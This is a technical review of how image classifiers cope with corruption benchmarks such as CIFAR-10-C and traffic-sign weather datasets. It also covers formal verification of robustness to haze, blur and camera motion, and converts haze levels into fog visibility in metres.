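The highest score in the table comes from Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They took a million CIFAR-style images from an image generator and mixed them with the real training images. They then repainted some images of both kinds in the styles of 1,000 paintings, which scrambles texture but keeps shape, and added simpler alterations such as erasing random patches. When they trained NoisyMix for the same length of time, it reached 92.8 percent, about 0.7 points less. That lead is fairly small, given that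 they report the best of three runs for each method.

AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 16 points over standard training, and methods from the next six years added about 4.5 more. The best network is now only 3.5 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones, which leaves limited room for the suite to distinguish between good methods.

Data augmentation was still a dominant approach in 2026, according to *Suppress and Diversify*. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) points to another approach, adapting a network already trained on a very large image collection to the task. Earlier work found that this can make networks substantially more robust than training from scratch. The networks in the table are mostly small ones trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so current image models might score higher.

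### When training images resemble the test

To follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes from AugMix and used no noise or blur. But training on image changes that merely resemble a test corruption can also prepare a network for it.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of each picture. None of the alterations was motion blur. Networks trained on geometric alterations, such as small shifts, still did much better on motion blur than a normally trained network, while those trained on colour changes did not. Overlaid shifted copies look a lot like a blurred picture.

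To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained in the ordinary way. They fed it images before and after an alteration and recorded how the numbers in its last hidden layer changed. Averaging these changes over many images gives each alteration t a position

f(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ],

where h(x) stands for the layer's output. Alterations with similar effects have positions close together. The distance from a training method to a test corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the training method.

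They used the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few relevant examples help a lot. In one experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

The team then trained networks with 512 different combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the training images were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception. Closeness also matched error poorly on fog for AutoAugment, one of the published training methods they tested, so the measure is less useful for the corruption most like haze.

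If resemblance explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in the original suite. They also set the severities so that a network with standard training would find the new suite about as hard as the old one. These are the average error rates for CIFAR-10, in percent, over ten training runs:

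| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | New suite | Share of the improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33 |

On the new suite, Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of Gaussian noise to training images, lost two-thirds of its advantage and did worse than AutoAugment, which it beats on CIFAR-10-C. On one new corruption, which imitates a lens that leaves coloured fringes along edges, its error was 59.5 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for standard training. A reader who had seen only the CIFAR-10-C score would have expected Patch Gaussian to reduce the error there.

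Mintun and colleagues tested whether the new suite is harder for any good network. On ImageNet, they found no consistent drop in five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different design. All three augmentation methods in the table also kept some of their advantage, so networks do learn something general from them.

The newest results show the same gap. The network from Siedel and colleagues that scores 93.5 percent on CIFAR-10-C scores 88.4 percent on the dissimilar corruptions, still far above the 70.5 percent they report for a network trained without their augmentations.

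Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should divide corruptions, as they do images, into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. Fifteen corruptions make a tiny test set by that standard. The four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich do not solve the problem, because they closely resemble the 15 in the main test.

### Twelve conditions on Belgian road signs

CURE-TSR stands for Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition. Temel and colleagues built it from video of Belgian roads and of scenes generated by a computer-game engine. They added the conditions to whole videos with Adobe After Effects, a film and television effects program, and then cut out the signs. The dataset has more than two million images of 14 sign types, including stop, yield, no entry and speed limit.

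The 12 conditions are rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, lens blur, Gaussian blur, a dirty lens, noise, loss of colour and codec errors (faults in the compressed video). The main test applies each condition at each of five levels to 3,334 images from the Belgian recordings, which gives 200,040 images in total. The rain and snow are simulated on images of real roads and signs.

The team trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 unaltered images. One was a small CNN, and the other six used older techniques that work from pixel values or edge directions.

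Codec errors reduced accuracy the most, by at least 30 percent at the first severity level and at least 46 percent at the fifth for every classifier. Lens blur, Gaussian blur and overexposure came next, each reducing accuracy by at least 27 percent under severe conditions. Temel and colleagues explain that these four conditions destroy or misplace the shapes in the image. Darkening reduced accuracy by only a few percent, because the classifiers rescaled the brightness of every image before classifying it. The small loss therefore reflects this preparation step more than the difficulty of reading a sign at dusk.

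The codec result also needs careful interpretation, because codec errors can shift parts of a video frame while the crop stays where the sign was. Some test images may therefore contain little or none of the sign, and no classifier could label those correctly.

The dirty-lens results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The team raised the level by laying more dirt patterns over the whole video frame, so the extra dirt may land on the sky instead of the sign. Accuracy therefore doesn't always change from one level to the next, and a flat curve doesn't show that a classifier can read signs through dirt. Testing that would require knowing how much of each sign the dirt covers.

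Haze has the opposite problem, because too many things change together. Temel and colleagues made it from a partly transparent gradient, smoothing, and adjustments to exposure, brightness and contrast, and positioned it by hand in each frame to give a sense of depth. This probably looks more like haze on a road than the uniform white that *DeepCert* mixes in. But if a classifier fails at level 4, we can't tell whether the smoothing, the exposure or the loss of contrast caused it, and level 4 doesn't correspond to any value of ε. The team says the complexity of the haze makes the results less intuitive to explain. The CNN performed fairly well under haze, while the edge-based classifiers lost accuracy steadily as the level rose.

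The team also added altered images to the training set. Adding mirror images lowered average accuracy by 6.78 percent, since many signs mean something else or nothing when flipped. Adding 3,080 altered Belgian images lowered it by 0.45 percent. Adding the same number of images from the game engine helped in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition.

These extra images covered every condition except haze, yet accuracy in haze rose for six of the seven classifiers, by 1.4 to 3.5 percent. Temel and colleagues suggest that training on blurred and overexposed images helped because haze resembles both, and Mintun and colleagues later measured a similar effect on CIFAR-10. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the game-engine images also showed signs from new angles and in new light, while the altered Belgian images were copies of signs already in the training set. The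 added variety of the game-engine images may account for much of the improvement.

### Searching a range of conditions on the German signs

The classifiers in the CURE-TSR study were weak even by the standards of the time. Berghoff and colleagues returned to GTSRB to test networks closer to those a manufacturer might use. They also preferred to choose conditions for the task and revise them as failures appeared, rather than publish another fixed set of images.

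Both of their networks labelled more than 97 percent of unaltered signs correctly. The more accurate one was pretrained on ImageNet and took 299×299-pixel images. The other was trained on GTSRB alone and took 32×32-pixel images. Training for both used random crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees, slight colour changes and some grey-scale versions.

The team chose conditions that might plausibly affect a sign or a camera, including image noise, blur, sharpening, rotation, shifting, rescaling, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour. Their worst-case score is stricter than an average over five severities, because an image counts as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong anywhere in a condition's range.

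The networks performed well under rotation and uniform changes of brightness, which resembled their training, but much worse under conditions closer to those on a street. In one test, the team brightened some parts of the image and darkened others, as happens when sunlight and shadow fall across a sign. In another, they placed a single sticker on the sign and varied its position, size and angle, and the networks showed very low robustness. The team also found groups of failed images with a common cause, such as direct sunlight or very low brightness.

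The case study also tested pairs of conditions, which *DeepCert* did not. The networks usually did worse on a pair than on either condition alone. For one pair, 94.7 percent of images passed the shifting test and 93.0 percent passed the rescaling test, but only 85.5 percent passed the combined test. At most 12.3 percent of images failed either single test (5.3 plus 7.0), while 14.5 percent failed the combined one. At least 2.2 percent of the images therefore failed only the combined test, and testing more corruptions one at a time would not have exposed those failures.

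Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with very limited resources and expect manufacturers' systems to be more robust on average. So their results are better evidence about which tests expose weaknesses than about how often cars misclassify signs.

### Training on simulated snow and rain

Images of snowy signs are scarce, so some researchers train one network to add snow to clear images, then train the classifier on the results to prepare it for snow. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops this approach as "model-based" training and includes tests on CURE-TSR.

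Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared several versions of it. Call the snow-making network G. It takes a clear image x and a set of numbers z that determine how the snow looks, and returns a snowy image G(x, z). Training then tries to find weights for the classifier f that keep

the average over images of [ the largest loss of f on G(x, z), over all allowed z ]

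as small as possible. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is, so the classifier practises on the most confusing snow that G can produce for each sign.

Finding the exact snow that gives the highest loss would take too long, so the team tried three approximations. The first needs the least computation and adds snow at random. The second makes ten random versions and trains on the one with the highest loss. The third needs the most computation and takes ten steps, changing z a little each time in the direction that raises the loss. All three need the same amount of computation after training, because the car would run only the classifier.

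The classifier was a small CNN, and the team trained it five times with each method. These are its average accuracies at level 5, the most severe, when the simulated weather in training was also at level 5:

| Training method | Snow (%) | Rain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | below 70 | 57.9 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Random simulated weather | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten versions | 76.2 | 59.5 |
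| Ten-step search | 75.8 | 62.8 |

Simulated snow gave a clear gain, but the gain in rain was much smaller. Training on random rain beat training on clear images by only 1.3 points.

Training on milder rain worked better. With level 2 rain in training, random simulation reached 66.1 percent on level 5 rain and the ten-step search reached 70.2 percent. Lowering the training level from 5 to 2 added more than 7 points for the search, more than the choice between the three methods did. The paper doesn't establish why. For snow, level 5 training did better on level 5 images. A developer would need to try several levels for each kind of weather, using images outside the final test to keep the score fair.

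The team also measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network that is 90 percent confident is right 90 percent of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. At level 5 it was above 30 percent for the networks trained on clear images and about 20 percent for those trained on simulated snow or rain. The improvement is useful, but a 20-point gap is still large, and a car that used such a network's confidence to decide when to ignore a sign would often act on a wrong answer.

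The method that needs the least computing may be good enough for snow. Its accuracy at level 5 was 0.3 points higher than that of the ten-step search, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 1.9 points higher. In rain, it was 4.1 points less accurate, a statistically significant loss (p = 0.016). This result doesn't support the more general recommendation by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, who say the method saves computing without a statistically significant loss at level 5. The other three of their four comparisons, which covered accuracy and calibration in both kinds of weather, showed no significant difference.

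AugMix's poor results don't show that it is a bad method, because it was trained without snow or rain, while the other methods were trained on imitations of the test conditions. The team also left out AugMix's penalty for inconsistent scores, an important part of the original method. In earlier experiments with simple changes in brightness and contrast, some of the same researchers found AugMix at least as accurate as model-based training.

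The comparison shows how to train for a condition that developers know about in advance. It can't show how the networks would perform in a kind of weather left out of training. It also can't show how they would perform in real snowfall, since the snow in CURE-TSR is generated by software.

### Suites and threshold tests compared

A fixed suite makes it easy to compare papers, because two teams that report CIFAR-10-C accuracy have tested their networks on the same pictures. Two haze thresholds are hardly comparable unless both teams used the same formula. Even with a fixed suite, small differences in how the images are handled can still affect scores. Mintun and colleagues note that applying corruptions in memory, instead of loading saved and compressed images, can change results, especially for fine-grained noise. RobustBench once resized ImageNet-C images unnecessarily, and when its maintainers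 fixed this in 2022, the top two networks swapped places.

Because the corruptions in a fixed suite are public, researchers can raise their scores, even unintentionally, by choosing training images that resemble the test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that existing networks may be overfitted to ImageNet-C. They added a second suite of more realistic corruptions as a check, but still rank networks by the original. Threshold tests can have the same problem, since a developer who knows the haze formula can train on images made with it.

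Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, point out that Hendrycks and Dietterich set the five severity levels by how the images look, so level 3 fog and level 3 noise need not be equally hard for a classifier. They suggest adjusting each perturbation until it lowers a standard network's accuracy by the same amount. On CIFAR-10 they aimed for a drop of about 10 points. To cause that drop, a wave-like distortion had to change the pixels about 50 times as much as Gaussian noise did, measured by mean squared difference. Levels set this way would depend on the network used to set them, because a different perturbation might be hardest for another network.

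A suite does have one technical advantage over *DeepCert*'s binary search. It tests each severity separately, so it records both results if a network fails at level 2 and recovers at level 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes gradually, to measure how often labels switch. When the image slowly changed in size, one common CNN changed its label between consecutive frames 15.6 percent of the time, or nearly five times per sequence. A single failure threshold would describe such an image poorly. The test counted any label change among 1,000 classes, including changes from one wrong answer to another, so switching between right and wrong is probably less frequent.

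A suite's average score is a poor measure of performance in haze, because fog is only one of 15 equally weighted corruptions. A method that improves accuracy in fog by 10 points raises the CIFAR-10-C average by only 0.67 points. The three kinds of noise together make up a fifth of the score.

A network can therefore get a better average while getting worse in fog, so someone choosing one for a foggy route by its overall score could pick one of the worst available. Croce and colleagues used 1,000 images with the most severe fog to test a standard network and three trained on adversarial examples. The standard network labelled 74.4 percent correctly, and the other three only 22.0 to 38.8 percent, even though adversarial training improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, according to the same documentation.

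RobustBench saves CIFAR-10 accuracy for every corruption and severity, so an engineer can look at the fog scores separately or weight the conditions by how often a vehicle encounters them. The fog scores measure accuracy on small images with simulated fog, and they may not predict accuracy on naturally degraded photographs.

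## Formal proofs over a range of perturbation levels

A corruption suite checks five severities of each corruption, and *DeepCert*'s binary search checks nine levels for each image. Neither examines the levels in between. Formal verification either proves that a network keeps the correct label at every level from 0 to a chosen limit, or finds a level at which the network fails. It takes far more computing than testing and works best when the perturbation follows a simple formula.

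### How a failure can hide between tests

Take the score a network gives the correct label and subtract the highest score among the wrong labels. The result is the margin, and the network is right wherever the margin is above zero. Suppose that for one image the margin depends on the haze level ε like this:

m(ε) = 1 − 20·ReLU(ε − 0.05) + 40·ReLU(ε − 0.11) − 20·ReLU(ε − 0.17).

In an invented network, the margin is 1 up to ε = 0.05, falls to −0.2 at 0.11, rises back to 1 at 0.17 and stays there. The network fails only between 0.10 and 0.12. A binary search starts at 0.5, where the label is correct, and then tests only larger values, so it records a threshold of 1.

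Testing at intervals of 0.01 would catch this failure but could miss a narrower one, and any finite set of tests leaves gaps. The example needs only three ReLUs, while *DeepCert*'s smallest networks have 70, as Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*.

### The haze query, constraint by constraint

For their proofs, Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, and extended it to handle haze. Given one image x, one haze colour C and one upper limit p, Marabou looks for a haze level ε, a hazy image x′ and a set of scores y that meet four conditions at once:

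1. y = M(x′). The scores are those that the network M computes from the hazy image.
2. 0 ≤ ε ≤ p. The haze level lies in the chosen range.
3. x′ᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εC for every i. Each of the 3,072 pixel values follows the haze formula, with the same ε for all of them.
4. yⱼ ≥ y_correct for at least one wrong label j. Some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

Together the conditions describe a failure. If they have no solution, Marabou returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network labels the image correctly at every haze level from 0 to p. "Satisfiable" means that Marabou has found a haze level in that range at which the network scores a wrong label at least as high as the correct one. An engineer can check this by applying that much haze to the image and running the network. If Marabou runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the network fails within the range.

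Most of the computation comes from the ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the rest is a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. But 70 ReLUs allow 2⁷⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10²¹. Verifiers avoid trying them all by first solving a looser problem. For example, if the input to a ReLU can lie between −1 and 3, then at an input of 1 the true output is 1, while the looser problem allows any output from 1 to 1.5. If the looser problem has no solution, neither does the real one, and the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU and solves the looser problem separately for each of its two cases, splitting more ReLUs as needed.

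Proofs also keep the binary search from missing the lowest perturbation level that causes a failure, which can happen when a network fails at 0.3 but passes a test at 0.5. Marabou's query covers the whole range from 0, so a failure at 0.3 also makes the query for 0 to 0.5 satisfiable, and the search converges on the lowest failing level.

### Thirty speed-limit signs

Paterson and colleagues ran this search on the two smallest traffic-sign networks, 1A and 1B, using the first 30 test images that the networks correctly labelled as 70 km/h. On all 30, the proved haze threshold equalled the one from testing. That is encouraging, but if testing gave the wrong threshold for 9 percent of images, a random sample of 30 would show no errors about one time in seventeen. Paterson and colleagues say they can't guarantee the same agreement on the rest of the test set.

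For the same images they also had Marabou find the smallest L∞ change that causes an error. They list six of the images:

| Image | L∞, 1A | L∞, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

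On image 4, network 1B withstands an L∞ change three times as large as 1A does, but 1A withstands more haze. Someone who chose by the L∞ proof would pick the network that fails with less haze. Image 52 shows the same pattern, although the paper's text swaps the two networks. On image 114, the L∞ thresholds are equal, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze.

The L∞ figures take only three values, 0.004 apart, so two networks with the same entry may still differ by an amount too small for the search to detect. This weakens the comparison for the four images with equal L∞ entries. The two measures do disagree on images 4 and 52, but six selected images can't show how often that happens.

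### A truck that fails in light haze

On CIFAR-10, Paterson and colleagues again used 30 images and the two smallest networks. Most results matched the tests, but one did not. Image 14 shows a truck, and network 4A labels it as follows:

| Haze level | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.002, 0.035, 0.050 | truck |
| 0.0723, 0.1, 0.15 | automobile |
| 0.18, 0.2, "0.03" | truck |
| 0.365 | bird |

The "0.03" stands between 0.2 and 0.365 in the original table and is probably a misprint for 0.3.

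Testing had found only the failure at a haze level of 0.365, because the classifier passed the test at 0.25 and the search moved on to higher levels. Marabou found a failure at 0.0723, about a fifth of the level found by testing.

This failure, however, lasts from 0.0723 to at least 0.15, so 20 evenly spaced tests, one every 0.05, would have caught it. The example is therefore stronger evidence against binary search than against testing in general. An engineer without a verifier could find many such failures by adding tests at coarsely spaced levels, but only a proof can show that no narrower failures remain.

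### The 2022 follow-up

Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *DeepCert*, later used haze queries to measure the speed of verifiers. They used *DeepCert*'s network 2A, which has 600 ReLUs, and a new CNN with 2,784 ReLUs that they trained on the same seven speed limits. They wrote 90 queries for each network. Each query checked whether the network fails at any haze level below 99 percent of the threshold that testing had found for an image.

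The new version of Marabou answered all 180 queries, each within an hour on a single processor thread. Marabou's older procedure answered all 90 queries for 2A but only two for the CNN. ERAN, a competing verifier, answered all 90 for 2A and 78 for the CNN. The new version takes a candidate solution to the looser problem, adds up how far each ReLU is from its true behaviour, and switches ReLU cases one at a time to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the candidate shows a real failure of the network.

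The new search wasn't necessary for haze. A simpler version of Marabou, without the new search but with the same initial bounds, also answered all 180 queries and took about 27 percent as long. The new search did help on the other problems in the study, most of which were L∞ queries.

Wu and colleagues report both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers but don't count them, so the number of tested thresholds that were too high is unknown. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because a satisfiable answer may not reveal a separate, earlier failure. If testing gives a threshold of 0.1, the search has established only that the label changes somewhere between 0.098 and 0.1. A failure at 0.0985 is below the 99 percent mark, but it may be the same failure located more precisely. Their remark that queries with lower limits tended to be easy to prove unsatisfiable is more informative. They conclude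 that testing often gets close to the true haze threshold, which suggests that early failures like the truck's are uncommon on these signs.

### Why haze is an easy case

Wu and colleagues suspect that testing does well here because haze has so few dimensions. The haze formula can be written as

x′ = x + ε(C − x).

In a haze query, only ε varies, so the image moves along a straight line, while an L∞ query lets every pixel value vary separately. The solve rates reflect this difference. The new Marabou answered every haze query on the CNN with 2,784 ReLUs, but only 73 of 90 L∞ queries on a CIFAR-10 network with 1,226 ReLUs.

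A straight line also allows a more direct method, which Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019. Along the line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Between crossings, the layer's output is linear in ε, so the same reasoning applies to the next layer. The method works through the network layer by layer and finds every value of ε at which a ReLU switches. Between neighbouring values, all scores are linear in ε, so the margin between the correct label and each rival is lowest at one of the two ends.

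In the invented example above, the switches are at 0.05, 0.11 and 0.17. Calculating the margin at those points and at 0 and 1 is enough to find the failure, and simple arithmetic then gives its exact edges, 0.10 and 0.12. For the truck, the method would find both ranges of failure and the recovery between them. An accuracy curve built this way would show the true accuracy at every haze level, which a curve built from a single threshold per image can't do.

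Some other perturbations also fit this form. For instance, the haze colour can vary. Replacing εC with a new unknown v for each of red, green and blue, where 0 ≤ v ≤ ε, gives x′ = (1 − ε)x + v. This is still linear, so one query covers haze of every colour. *DeepCert*'s contrast formula is linear in 1/(1 − ε) before clipping, and clipping a value z to between 0 and 1 equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Any upper limit on ε below 1 therefore gives a query of the kind Marabou can handle, although Paterson and colleagues encoded only haze.

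### Colour, blur and camera motion

Semantify-NN (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020) handles colour shifts and lighting adjustments. As Paterson and colleagues describe it, the method adds layers before the network to apply the change. The input to the combined network is then the size of the colour shift, not the image, and an existing Lp verifier can bound that number. *DeepCert* leaves the network unchanged and encodes the change in the query.

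Gaussian blur is harder because its weights depend on the standard deviation σ through an exponential, so each pixel follows a curve as σ grows. Brückner and Lomuscio avoided the curve in 2024 by using blur kernels with a strength that enters linearly. In the simplest case, with B for a fixed blur and t for its strength, the image becomes

x′ = (1 − t)x + t·B(x).

This perturbation mixes the sharp image linearly with one blurred copy, so any method that works for haze also works here. The result differs somewhat from a milder Gaussian blur. A half-strength mix still contains a faint sharp copy of every edge, while a milder blur softens the edge itself, so a proof for one doesn't carry over to the other.

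Camera motion bends the path further. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, May 2026) presents a verification method for camera motion. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign seen from two angles. When the camera turns, each pixel shows a different point of the original image. Calculating that point's position involves dividing by depth, and the pixel's brightness depends on what is there. In one of the paper's examples, a pixel on a stop-sign image goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through 10 degrees.

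Durand and colleagues enclose this curve between straight lines. They split the range of angles in two, sample the pixel's value at several angles in each part, and fit one line below the samples and one above. The true curve might still cross a line between two samples, so they calculate the fastest rate at which the pixel's value can change. If that rate is 0.1 per degree and the samples are half a degree apart, the value midway between two samples can differ from either by at most 0.025. They use such limits to shift each line until it can't cross the curve, then pass the lines for all pixels to a verifier.

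They applied this to 100 images from each dataset, using networks from the verification contest VNN-COMP. These are some of the percentages of images for which they proved that the label stays correct:

| Camera change | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 7 | 0 |

Roll rotates the image in its own plane, a change that is common in network training. Pitch and yaw alter the perspective. Moving the camera by up to a metre instead of turning it gave 21 to 83 percent on CIFAR-10 and again zero on GTSRB.

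The zeros don't show that the traffic-sign networks fail on every image, because the straight lines enclose more images than a real camera could produce. The verifier may therefore find a failure on an image that no camera movement would create. The GTSRB runs also timed out 178 times. The black borders that appear where the turned camera's view extends past the edge of the original picture don't seem to explain the zeros. Durand and colleagues got the same result when they filled those borders with reflected image content.

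When the camera moves sideways or forwards, the method assumes a flat scene with nothing in front of the scene, but it doesn't need this assumption for pure rotation. The assumption suits traffic signs better than three-dimensional CIFAR-10 subjects such as frogs. Large angles are a more serious problem. The proofs covered 76 percent of handwritten digits for yaw up to 1 degree, 25 percent at 5 degrees and none at 10.

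### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP gives a wider view, because it runs many verifiers on the same problems. These are results from 2026 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Network | Parameters | Perturbation | Proved | Failure found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CNNs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
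| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | L∞ of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised CNNs, GTSRB | 0.9–1.8 million | L∞, five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CNNs, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Digit classifier with image generator | 0.3–0.9 million | shear | 64 | 8 | 0 |

Verifiers can now handle networks far larger than 70 ReLUs. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which takes full-size photographs. But success doesn't depend only on size. The winner failed to solve 77 of the 200 transformer problems, even though the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. Transformers are harder to verify partly because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The selection of images also affects the results, since the organisers excluded those that a basic method could already verify from the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets.

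A high share of successful proofs may also reflect a small perturbation range. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. Durand and colleagues' 5-degree range is 20,000 times that angle.

The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning they round their weights or the signals between layers to −1 or 1. This saves memory and power but makes the output change in jumps. The benchmark has only nine images, each tested with five limits on pixel change, and no verifier proved any of the 45 cases robust. The winning verifier found real failures in 36 of them, so the lack of proofs is due more to the networks than to the verifiers.

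Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers accuracy considerably. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reach about 95 percent accuracy on clean images. One CIFAR-10 network in the contest reaches 83.5 percent, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0 percent of test images safe against L∞ changes of 2/255. A similar network trained for 8/255 reaches only 57.2 percent, with 35.5 percent of images proved safe.

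None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses haze, blur or contrast. Most of the image benchmarks still limit how much pixels can change, so progress in the contest is little direct evidence of progress on bad weather. The tools should still transfer well to haze, because a haze query has only one free number and is usually much easier than a query with thousands.

### One image, one formula, one range

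An "unsatisfiable" result for a haze query covers only one photograph. A frame taken a few metres closer to the same sign needs its own proof, as does the same photograph after the network is retrained. Proving every image in a test set is possible but slow. The simpler Marabou needed about 50 seconds per query on Wu and colleagues' CNN. At that rate, one query for each of the 4,110 speed-limit images would take about 57 hours on a single thread, and a nine-step search for every image's threshold would take about three weeks, though easier queries would shorten this. The thresholds would give an exact accuracy curve for those images, but accuracy on other signs would still be a statistical estimate, as it is with testing.

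The proof also applies only to the formula used to simulate the perturbation. A guarantee for uniform white haze up to level 0.5 doesn't extend to patchy haze, haze combined with blur, or haze at 0.51. No verifier can check whether the formula resembles real haze.

Some counterexamples don't need an engineer's attention. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined whether a person would accept the network's new label for counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found under small L∞ changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, their counts imply that the new label was reasonable for 35 of 615 counterexamples, or about 6 percent. With haze, the problem grows towards the top of the range. At ε = 1 the image is a blank square, so a query that includes ε = 1 is satisfiable for every sign whose label differs from the one the network gives that square.

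Finally, a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the 2026 contest, the organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step, so the label can differ between the proof and the running system when scores are nearly tied. The organisers now re-run every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. They have no such simple check for an "unsatisfiable" answer, and one of their longer-term goals is to have proofs that a separate program can verify.

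## How realistic and how strong the perturbations should be

A haze threshold of 0.225 means a network misclassifies a sign once the formula has replaced 22.5 percent of each pixel's value with white. An engineer would want to know what weather that represents and whether a person could still read the sign. For fog, researchers can use physics to convert the strength into visibility in metres. Most other perturbations have no such conversion, so researchers have set their strength by testing people or measuring real photographs.

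### From haze level to metres

Koschmieder's law describes how fog changes the light that reaches a camera. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use it to add fog to clear driving images:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is the light that would reach the camera from an object in clear air, A is the background light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. The distance d is in metres, and a larger β means thicker fog.

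*DeepCert*'s haze formula, x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, has the same form. A road sign is flat, so every part of it is at nearly the same distance from the camera. The two formulas then agree if the haze colour C equals A and

ε = 1 − exp(−βd).

Visibility, V, is the distance at which only 5 percent of an object's light gets through. Setting t to 0.05 gives β = 2.996/V, or about 3/V, and solving for distance gives

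d = −ln(1 − ε) · V/3.

In fog with a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.03. On one speed-limit sign, Paterson and colleagues found thresholds of 0.225 and 0.451 for their two smallest networks. In this fog, the first network would misread the sign from beyond about 8.5 m (0.255/0.03) and the second from beyond about 20 m (0.600/0.03). A car at 50 km/h covers those distances in 0.6 and 1.4 seconds.

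The same calculation for other visibilities gives these distances in metres:

| Haze level | Visibility 50 m | 100 m | 300 m | 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 25.5 | 85 |
| 0.451 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 40 | 120 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

Meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below 1,000 m. In the lightest fog, a sign 30 m away has a haze level of 0.09. That level reaches 0.5 only when visibility drops to about 130 m. The upper half of *DeepCert*'s haze scale therefore represents thick fog or distant signs.

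The haze level also changes as a car approaches a sign. At 100 m visibility, it falls from 0.83 at 60 m from the sign to 0.26 at 10 m. This complicates the proposal to switch networks at a haze level of 0.7, because the system would need the distance to the sign, as well as a sensor reading of the fog's density, to determine which network to use.

Stating fog in metres also avoids words like "heavy", whose meanings vary between datasets. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses "heavy" for a visibility of 300 to 500 m. Mohamed and Huang call 150 m moderate and regard anything above 300 m as mild haze that ordinary cameras can manage.

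### What the conversion assumes

GTSRB doesn't record how far the car was from each sign. Each threshold applies to a single photograph, and a closer one would show the sign in more detail and might have a different threshold. So the 8.5 m figure strictly holds only if the photograph was taken from about 8.5 m away. It may be safer to start from an assumed distance and calculate the visibility at which each network fails. If the photograph was taken from 20 m, the weaker network fails when visibility drops below about 235 m, and the stronger one when it drops below about 100 m.

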